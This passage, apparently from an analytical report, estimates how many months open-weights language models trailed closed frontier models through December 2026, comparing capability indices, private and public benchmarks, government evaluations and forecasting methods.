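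Both figures are correct. The first is the time from GPT-4's release until an open-weights model matched it, and the second is the time between the first closed model to reach the open model's score and the open model's release. They differ so much because the best closed score rose by only four points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An open-weights model that passed GPT-4 by three points had therefore almost caught up with every closed model released since.

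The October study also counted near misses. It treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The study's average lag was much shorter, at 3.5 months, probably because Epoch averaged over score levels. If each stretch of the scale is weighted by its width, the scores on the October table between GPT-4's 125.61 and the best open-weights score of 139.63 have an average lag of about 108 days, almost exactly the published figure. GPT-4's level is at the very bottom of that range, so its long lag would hardly have affected the average.

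The estimated lag also depends on how capability is measured. At the start of November 2024, the best open-weights model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The first closed model at its level was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the standing lag was about four and a half months. That same month, Cottier put the answer to much the same question at a year. His team had used individual benchmarks, which can give different dates for when open models caught up with a closed one. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 38% for Llama 3 70B and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. By that test, open models had reached GPT-4's level by April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1, though a five-point difference is about the size of the measurement error. On a harder test, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1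 405B, to replicate GPT-4's coding ability.

Finally, the second study covered another year of releases, including R1. This is the only cause of the difference that reflects real change in the models, and it probably contributes the least.

For planning, 3.5 months is the better guide to how far a new open-weights leader typically trailed closed models in this period, but individual lags can be much longer. An open equivalent of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, took 16 months to appear, so someone who expected one that summer would have been wrong by a year.

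Epoch AI acknowledged that the October study lacked scores for several new open-weights models because they did not yet have enough test results. The best open-weights model with a score was DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, which put the standing lag on 30 October 2025 at 317 days. The May 2026 edition includes the July Qwen3, which reduces the standing lag on that date to 197 days. Epoch had guessed that gpt-oss-120b would turn out better than the updated R1. It scored 1.4 points lower, but Epoch had correctly warned that the gap looked too large.

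### Raschka's series to December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, extended the record to 3 December 2026 and calculated each major model's lag at release. He used a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, to put the models on a common scale from 2024 onwards.

| Open-weights model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
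| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The dates show which closed models the first three figures refer to. GPT-4o came out 71 days before Llama 3.1, o1-preview came out 130 days before R1, and GPT-5.5 came out 95 days before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Raschka named the other two closed models himself. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Ergo matched Claude Fable 5.

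Surprisingly, R1 has one of the two shortest lags of the period on the ECI, at 34 days, but the second longest in Raschka's list. The two indices differ on whether R1 was as good as o1-mini. On the ECI, R1 scored three points higher than o1-mini, and the first closed model to match it was the full o1. On the Progress Index, R1 was no better than o1-preview, which came out three months before the full o1, so the lag is longer.

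Llama 3.1 shows that small differences can change the estimated lag. Its lag is 33 days in Epoch's May 2026 table and 71 days in the Progress Index. Epoch's October 2025 table also gives 71 days, because the chat version of the model scores 128.05 there, just under GPT-4o.

Ergo does not belong in a trend for the open frontier. It was the best American open-weights model when Amazon published it on 1 December 2026, but K3.1 Pro had scored higher a month before. The remaining four lags rise and then fall. The lag falls by half if the trend starts with R1, but by one week in more than two years if it starts with Llama 3.1.

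Raschka also calculated the standing lag for 3 December 2026. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, from 64 on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The American open-weights leader, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so it trailed K3.1 Pro, the Chinese leader, by about three months.

### The account by eras

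In August 2026 SemiAnalysis argued against using a single index across all these years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Its analysts divided the history of language models into three eras and computed their four-benchmark average with different tests for each. They then measured how long open models took to catch up with the first closed model of each era.

The early era ran until 2024, and its tests cover school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, and its tests include competition mathematics and expert-level questions. R1 started 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update closed the gap, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The analysts date the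 agentic era from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its tests consist of long coding, research and customer-service tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

SemiAnalysis concluded that the catch-up time halves with each era and called the pattern remarkably consistent. But the pattern rests on only three data points, and each depends on how the comparison is set up. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the catch-up time falls by less than a third rather than half. The first era's catch-up time also depends on the start date. Llama 3.1 came almost 20 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but under 17 months after OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Epoch's table also places two open-weights models from April 2024, Llama 3 70B and Mistral's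 Mixtral 8x22B, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis compares one open and one closed model at a time, so it could easily miss an earlier match.

The more useful part of the account describes a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, other companies work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. The ECI record fits this well. Llama 3.1 closed the gap in July 2024, o1-preview reopened it in September, R1 nearly closed it in January 2025, and a new round of closed models had reopened it by April. Open models will therefore seem about to take the lead to someone who measures only at the low points, and hopelessly behind to someone who measures just after a jump.

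### What holds on every index

On every index discussed here, open-weights models followed the closed frontier within months but did not take a lasting lead. The longest lag at release measured for a leading open-weights model in these two years was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, and the shortest was about a month. According to Epoch AI, American companies developed every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023, and the models that set that frontier after GPT-4 were all closed. The closest to an exception came in August 2026, when SemiAnalysis wrote that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on its agentic tests, though SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

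The claim that the lag steadily shrank depends on the index.

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | 105 days for V3, 34 for R1 | 229 days for V3.2, 153 for Kimi K2.6 |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months for V3 | 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026 |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 130 days for R1 | 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro |
| Catch-up by era (SemiAnalysis) | 8.5 months | 4.8 to 6 months |

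Three of the four measures show a decline, but they are not independent. Artificial Analysis produces two of the indices and supplied some of the scores for the third. Dborin also relied on its Intelligence Index when he wrote that the gap had been shrinking reliably since summer 2024. When *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew such a chart with the ECI, the result was clearly different, and the steep fall at the end looked like a peculiarity of the Artificial Analysis index. The high starting point is also doubtful, because version 4.1 of the index is a poor measure of models from 2024.

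The rise on the ECI depends heavily on the low value for R1. K2.6's lag is only seven weeks longer than V3's. The evidence for 2024 and 2025 therefore suggests that the lag fluctuated, usually between one and eight months, rather than rising or falling steadily. Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*, is slightly too optimistic in describing open models as getting closer to the best closed ones, since it also lists a lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

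### Why the gap narrowed around R1

Open models gained almost seven points on the ECI in the 25 days between the releases of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. People have offered four explanations for this gain, and each can be checked against the dates.

**Slower closed releases.** Llama 3.1 closed the gap mostly because closed models had improved little. SemiAnalysis pointed out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, so they added little capability. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the best Llama model gained almost 16 points while the closed frontier gained four. Slow closed progress doesn't explain R1, which caught up even though the closed frontier rose by nearly 13 points between June and December 2024, its fastest climb of the period.

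As closed developers release models more often, the same lag puts open models more generations behind. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading closed developers released a new model every 213 days on average in the early era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. A four-month lag therefore spanned less than one closed generation in 2023 and more than two in 2026. Companies also hold finished models back for testing. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before release, so a lag based on public dates understates OpenAI's lead.

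**Sparse architectures.** DeepSeek-V3 is sparse because, like V4, it is a mixture of experts. The usual estimate of the computation needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × fragments of training text

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Epoch estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek therefore trained on almost as much text as Meta with less than a tenth of the computation, and V3 scored four points higher.

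Sparsity made V3 affordable, but it can't explain R1's jump, since R1 has the same architecture as V3. Sparsity also does not guarantee a good model. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, and it did not improve on V3.

Reasoning training best explains the jump. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further to reason at length before answering. The extra training raised the score by 6.7 points and, by Epoch's estimates, used 6% to 18% as much computation as training V3, depending on the edition of the table. OpenAI had needed a new kind of model to pull ahead, but copying the essential idea took little computation.

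Published research only partly explains how other companies copied o1. OpenAI did not publish its method, but every major lab was publishing work on reasoning by mid-2024, and other companies knew from o1 that the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect of that knowledge to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. It also cites a small academic team that came close to matching Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information.

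DeepSeek published the full recipe with R1, yet the lag on the ECI grew during 2025, which suggests that publication was not what had narrowed the gap. Publication seems to have helped other open developers catch up with DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen3 matched R1 three months after its release. Closed developers could read the same paper, as Epoch AI noted, so an open recipe does not favour developers who are behind.

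A company can collect many answers from a stronger model and train its own on them, a practice usually called distillation. After R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the API into revealing o1's hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic later made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs clearly works. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's outputs, and it scores 136.37 in Epoch AI's October table, compared with 127.51 for Llama 3.3 70B. That gain of almost nine points is larger than the average gap between open and closed models, and it brought the smaller model within two points of R1. The amounts of data are modest. Epoch AI estimated that such a transfer from R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may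 have collected 100 billion from Claude.

DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, however, while OpenAI hid o1's, so the experiment shows the most that distillation could have done for R1. The timing does not fit especially well either, because Anthropic's accusations concern a later period, when the lag on the ECI was longer. If distillation alone had closed the gap in January 2025, it should have kept the gap closed. Epoch AI judged that distillation could cut the computing power a company needs several-fold, but that a model still has to learn much of its reasoning by its own trial and error. Distillation is a plausible but unproven contributing cause for R1.

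In the same essay, Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenfold disadvantage in computing power probably can't close the gap completely, even with all these methods together, because the leaders benefit from most of them too. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that the lag had stayed roughly constant because the difference in computing power had too.

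Epoch's estimates for the ten releases partly fit that view. After Llama 3.1, none used more than 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and V3.2 used only about a quarter more than V3 had a year earlier. Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. But the size of a single training run predicts little about a model's score by itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, used about a hundred times as much computation as R1 and scored two points lower. The essay's argument is mainly about total budgets, most of which go on experiments, and the data on those budgets are too sparse to show whether the difference between open and closed developers grew during 2025.

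## Why private and specialised tests show a longer lag

Open-weights models look almost twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones. The owner of a private benchmark keeps its questions secret so that developers can't easily train on them. The main evidence is a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks by the team that runs WeirdML, a private coding test. The best open models trailed the closed frontier by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The public figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, which is based on the ECI.

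### How the 17-benchmark study timed the lag

The team measured the lag on each test separately rather than combining the tests into an index. It set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and counted the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weights model crossing it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the team recorded a lag of 4.3 months for each one and dated it January 2025, when R1 came out.

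Eight of the benchmarks are private, including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), the ARC-AGI puzzles, METR's time horizons and WeirdML itself. The nine public ones include older tests of knowledge and school mathematics and newer coding tests. Together they gave about 110 data points.

Few benchmarks have been run on every important model. The researchers rejected a data point if an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the lag. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it only to keep some points it had rejected.

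The lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both the public and private tests. Because the two groups share no tests, a single unusual benchmark can't have produced the trend in both. The early part of the trend is less reliable because some scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers.

This method tends to give longer lags than the lag at release because it counts every gap that an open model closes, not only the one at its highest score. Suppose DeepSeek's V4-Pro had scored 40% on the official version of ARC-AGI-2. It would have matched closed models from November 2025, five months earlier, so its lag at release would be five months. It would also have been the first open-weights model to pass the much lower score of xAI's Grok 4, which came out nine and a half months before V4, and the team would record both lags. The figure of 8 to 10 months is therefore comparable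 with the 4 to 6 months from the same study, not with the 93 days that Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026.

WeirdML had already shown a long lag in 2025. Models get five attempts at each of its 19 unusual machine learning problems, and the best attempt is scored. R1 had overtaken o1-preview on the ECI, but on WeirdML neither R1 nor its May 2025 update matched OpenAI's reasoning models. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weights model had caught up. This evidence comes from one benchmark with few models near the top, and the team called its conclusions tentative.

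### Government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

The best independent check comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Its later evaluations show where the lag is largest.

CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a few weeks after its release in November 2025. K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament. But on Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about ten points behind Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. SWE-bench Verified is public, so the lag depends on the type of task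 as well as on whether the questions are secret.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro differed more from the developer's own figures than any other did. DeepSeek's results showed V4-Pro to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5 and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them were private: a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. CAISI combined the results with a formula much like the ECI's. V4-Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

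Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after V4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The drop from V4's eight-month lag to six months is weak evidence that open models were catching up, because this assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. On the seven other benchmarks outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored within about two points of each other.

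### Lags in cybersecurity and furniture assembly

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weights model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity ECI in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

Other groups have reported similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months in July 2026. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in the length of hacking task that models can complete. Lyptus estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

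The lag AISI measured had shrunk from the six to ten months it found for open models released between January and September 2025. At least for hacking, that contradicts the 17-benchmark study, which found a growing lag. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

The same open-weights model can have very different lags on different tests:

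| Open-weights model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
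| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index (Raschka) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

Longer tasks seem to lengthen the lag. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on AISI's short tasks, but only a seven-month-old model on its longer network tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

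Epoch AI also found a long lag in a test unrelated to hacking, which used 60 photos from three builds to measure how well models reason about IKEA furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weights models trailed by about seven months. If the rise had been steady, a seven-month lag would equal about 36 percentage points, enough for users to notice.

### Testing the explanations

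**Training towards public benchmarks** would raise open models' scores on public tests and make the lag on those tests understate the real one. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind. He writes that they can afford this because they buy training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, at a steep discount after the leading American companies have paid very high prices for them. If an environment resembles a test in a popular index, the followers can keep up on that test.

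Zhipu's results on hacking tests fit this explanation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged by that benchmark alone, it had no lag, but it was at least six months behind on Epoch AI's index for the same field. However, a developer can get a flattering result without any special training by choosing which scores to publish. Such selection probably explains some of the difference between two and eight months for V4-Pro.

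CAISI's two software tests allow a fairer comparison, because CAISI ran both itself.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4-Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on PortBench. Training towards the public test could explain some of that increase, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, drops just as far, and the four models rank in the same order on both tests. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better, as a harder test would. Lambert called it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to attribute the Chinese companies' standing to overfitting alone. When GLM-5.3's scores raised the same doubt, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* said the simplest explanation was that Zhipu is very good at its work. Training towards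 benchmarks is probably the largest single bias in the public figure, but it can't account for the whole difference.

**Leaked questions.** A model's score rises if test questions end up in its training text. Closed developers collect text from the same internet, so leaks make the lag on public tests look too short only if open developers filter out test questions less carefully, which the WeirdML team suspects. CAISI's hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond helps separate the effect of leaks from that of practice on popular tests, because its challenges are public but DeepSeek's report did not feature it. V4-Pro solved an estimated 32% of the challenges, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. Since V4-Pro did poorly even though the questions could have leaked, leaks probably matter less than practice.

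**Poor hosting.** Owners of private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's API, so they often run the open model through another company that promises to keep no data. These hosts sometimes introduce faults that make a model slightly worse. The faults lengthen the measured lag, mostly on private tests. WeirdML, METR and Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) all use outside hosts.

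CAISI avoided the problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own rented servers. To check the setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score for V4-Pro on GPQA Diamond, and Zhipu's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. It still found lags of eight months for V4-Pro and six months for GLM-5.2, so bad hosting can't explain most of the lag on private tests. The check is incomplete, since both tests consist of short questions and a fault might show up only in long agent tasks. Settings also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

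**Private benchmarks may test proportionally more closed models.** Every score contains some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is often a lucky one. If a model's true level is 49% and its measured score typically varies by two points, it has about a 31% chance of crossing a 50% threshold. If a benchmark tests one open model and five closed ones at that level, the chance that at least one closed model crosses is 84%. Closed models will therefore tend to cross too early, which lengthens the measured lag. The WeirdML team acknowledges this bias but did not correct for it. Public tests have the same bias, so it explains the longer lag on private tests only if those test proportionally fewer open models.

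Privileged access to the questions also exaggerates the lag by raising closed models' scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI questions pass through closed developers' APIs whenever someone tests their models. Those two families account for four of the eight private benchmarks. But open models are also well behind on WeirdML and PortBench, which their owners run themselves, so privileged access is not the whole cause either.

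CAISI's comparison has another bias in the same direction, because for its July assessment it tested closed models with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards and might see a smaller gap, especially in hacking.

The rest of the longer lag reflects a real difference in ability that popular tests miss. Large closed developers have more varied training data and more business customers who report what fails, so their models should do better on unfamiliar work. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real tasks is even longer than on private benchmarks, though it calls this speculation. However, the known biases in the private figure mostly make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI's six to eight months is therefore the best estimate of the general lag in the first half of 2026, since it includes private tests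 and avoids the hosting problem.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All these lags leave out any stronger models that closed developers have not released. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding them back. A simple correction is

lag behind the best existing closed model ≈ public lag + time the closed developer held its model back

If a developer finishes a closed model three months before releasing it, an open-weights model with a public lag of four months is really about seven months behind. This delay varies widely, and outsiders usually learn of it late, if at all. A delay as long as GPT-4's 218 days would have more than doubled most of the lags in this period.

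Open developers also hold models back, although usually for less time. Moonshot opened paid access to K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, and Zhipu at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Comparing what open and closed developers can build requires subtracting that delay.

The public lag can also shrink because closed developers delay releases, even if open models are not improving any faster. In August 2026, Axios reported that some American companies were slowing their releases over security risks. If they hold back their best models while Chinese companies keep publishing theirs, the best closed models available to the public will stop improving, and open models will catch up sooner. A company choosing among available models would still face a smaller gap.

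### Which figure to use

The most useful lag estimate comes from the test that most resembles the work in question. If the estimates still cover a range, it is safer to plan for the end where a mistake would do more harm.

- For short questions, mathematics and routine coding, use the public figure of 4 to 6 months. Popular benchmarks contain a lot of this kind of work, so even a model trained towards them will probably do it well.
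- For long agent tasks or unusual work, plan on 6 to 10 months. Before buying hardware or ending a contract for a closed model, run the open model on a few dozen of your own unpublished tasks.
- Security teams should plan on four months. The cyber estimates run from four to seven, and preparing too early costs less than preparing too late.
- For visual and spatial work such as reading assembly photos, use seven months, but treat it as a rough figure because it rests on one small benchmark.
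- To judge what the leading closed developers can already do in private, take the 6 to 8 months from CAISI and add an allowance for unreleased models. Three months is a reasonable guess, and GPT-4's seven is a reasonable upper case.
- To see whether open models are catching up, follow one test run by one group over time. Going from CAISI's eight months for V4-Pro to Raschka's 93 days for K3.1 Pro would suggest a dramatic improvement, most of which could come from the change of test.

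## Forecasting when open models will match a given closed model

Forecasters usually predict when an open model will catch up either by adding a typical lag to the closed model's release date or by fitting a line to past lags and extending it. In 2026 the first method was often right to within a month or two. The second method gave 3 December 2026 as the date the lag would reach zero, but the best open-weights model was about three months behind on that date.

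### Adding a typical lag

The first method needs one formula:

match date = release date of the closed model + typical lag

Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed frontier at the start of December 2026. Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three different lags give three dates:

| Typical lag | Source of the lag | Forecast match for Fable 5.2 |
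|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for early 2026, counting near misses | 9 March 2027 |
| 6 months | The same data, without near misses | 9 May 2027 |
| 9 months | Middle of the 8 to 10 months on private tests in *How far behind are open models?* | 9 August 2027 |

The dates differ because each lag uses a different definition of a match. The March date suits someone who will accept an open model that scores slightly below the closed one on public benchmarks, and the August date suits someone whose work is unusual.

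The method can be checked against closed models that are already a few months old. The next table adds four months to the release dates of five closed models. For the last three, it uses Raschka's dates and Progress Index scores. He lists only major open releases, so an open model he left out may have matched one of these closed models sooner.

| Closed model | Index | Release plus 4 months | Open-weights match | Match compared with forecast |
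|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ECI | 7 December 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 134 days later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECI | 18 March 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 71 days later |
| GPT-5.5 | Progress Index | 23 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 days earlier |
| Claude Fable 5 | Progress Index | 9 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 26 days later |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 1 January 2027 | 4 November 2026 | 58 days earlier |

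Assuming a four-month lag worked well on the Progress Index but badly on the ECI, where even six months would have been too short for GPT-5. This is partly because the table requires a higher score to count as a match, while Epoch's four-month average also counts scores that fall just short. A lag calculated only from closed models that open models have already matched is also too short for the newest closed models.

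Progress Index scores give a second estimate of when open models will match Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has 368 points, and the best open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 337. Fable 5's score must be between 323 and 337, because it was the first closed model to reach Amazon Ergo's score but did not reach K3.1 Pro's. The top closed score therefore rose by 31 to 45 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. If the top open score rises at that pace from K3.1 Pro's release on 4 November, it will reach 368 between mid-February and early April 2027. That agrees with the four-month forecast, though both depend on the same index.

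### Extending a trend line

The second method assumes that the lag itself changes steadily. If the lag is L₀ months today and shrinks by k months every month, then

lag after t months = L₀ − k × t

and it reaches zero after L₀/k months. The same line can date the match for one closed model. The match comes when the time since the model's release equals the lag, so for a model released today

t = L₀ / (1 + k)

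In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to open models' lag behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since about summer 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

The advice was a joke, as the rest of the post explains. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis measures, averaged the lags for each month and fitted a new line. It was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding accounted for much of the improvement, with a lag that had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. Dborin concluded that the same data could support a prediction of parity by Christmas or of a lag that is steady at five months and might even be growing.

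Raschka calculated that the standing lag on 3 December was 93 days. He used the Progress Index, so this is not an exact test of Dborin's line, but a difference between indices is unlikely to account for a three-month miss. The flat line was closer, with an error of just under two months. Amazon did publish a large open-weights model that week, Ergo, on 1 December, but it was about six months behind.

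The gap on Dborin's own index had also moved little towards zero. On 17 June, yaroslavvb found that the newest open leader, GLM-5.2, trailed closed models by 3.4 months on version 4.1 of the index. A straight line from the 9.8 months he measured for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to zero in December 2026 falls by about 0.4 months per month. For Fable 5, released on 9 June, that line implies an open-weights match around the end of July. On 1 September, the best open model was still two points below Fable 5 on version 4.1.1, according to Mozilla.

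The line was a poor guide because the lag in coding had already fallen from 15 months to one or two, and could shrink little further unless open models took the lead. For the overall lag to keep shrinking at the old rate, the lags on other skills would have had to shrink enough to make up for coding, but most of them were growing.

For the lag to shrink by 0.4 months every month, open models must improve 1.4 times as fast as closed models did over the same range of scores. They must keep up this pace until they draw level, even though they have less to copy as they get closer.

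Open models have improved at about that speed on one measure. In September 2026, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that they doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after about 11 months, in summer 2027. Dborin and Mozilla published within about three months of each other, so the choice of measure can move a trend-based forecast of parity by more than half a year.

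SemiAnalysis claims that catch-up time halves with each era, which implies that it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Catch-up took 4.8 months in the agentic era, so it would take about 2.4 months in the next one. But forecasters can't use this rule to date the next catch-up until someone decides that a new era has begun.

### The disagreement over Mythos

Claude Mythos is the version of Anthropic's strongest model that the company reserves for approved organisations. Anthropic describes Fable as the same underlying model with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, expected open models to take 8 to 12 months to match Mythos. The writer and technology investor Ramez Naam expected about four months.

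K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, is the first open-weights model known to have passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. In December the UK's AI Security Institute also found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. If Mollick and Naam were counting from June, Naam forecast October 2026, which was a few weeks too early, and Mollick forecast February to June 2027, which was at least three months too late.

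The verdict changes if the clock starts on another day:

| Start of the count | Time until 4 November 2026 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, if in mid-February | 8.6 months | Mollick |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6.9 months | Mollick, by a month or so |
| Fable 5 on general release, 9 June | 4.9 months | Naam |

SemiAnalysis assumed the February date to estimate how long Anthropic held the model back. The April row is also uncertain, because Mythos Preview was an earlier model than Mythos 5 and an open-weights model may have matched Mythos Preview before November.

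Naam comes out ahead judged by the date that matters to most users, when they could first buy the closed model. The result is less clear for hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming. On 16 October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weights model trailed closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which puts it level with closed models from between mid-March and mid-April. Open models had therefore not caught up with the June release on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index by Naam's date.

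### Whether the gap settles, closes or grows

A forecaster who has only a few years of data needs some idea of why a lag should shrink or stay put. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a simple mechanism. Gan is an economist, and the paper is about a pause in AI development agreed between two rival countries, but the equations apply to any leader and follower. The follower improves in two ways. It does research of its own at speed a, and it copies from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap changes at the rate

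dG/dt = ν − a − δ × G

A large gap shrinks because there is a lot to copy, and a small gap grows because there is little. The gap settles where the two effects balance:

G* = (ν − a) / δ

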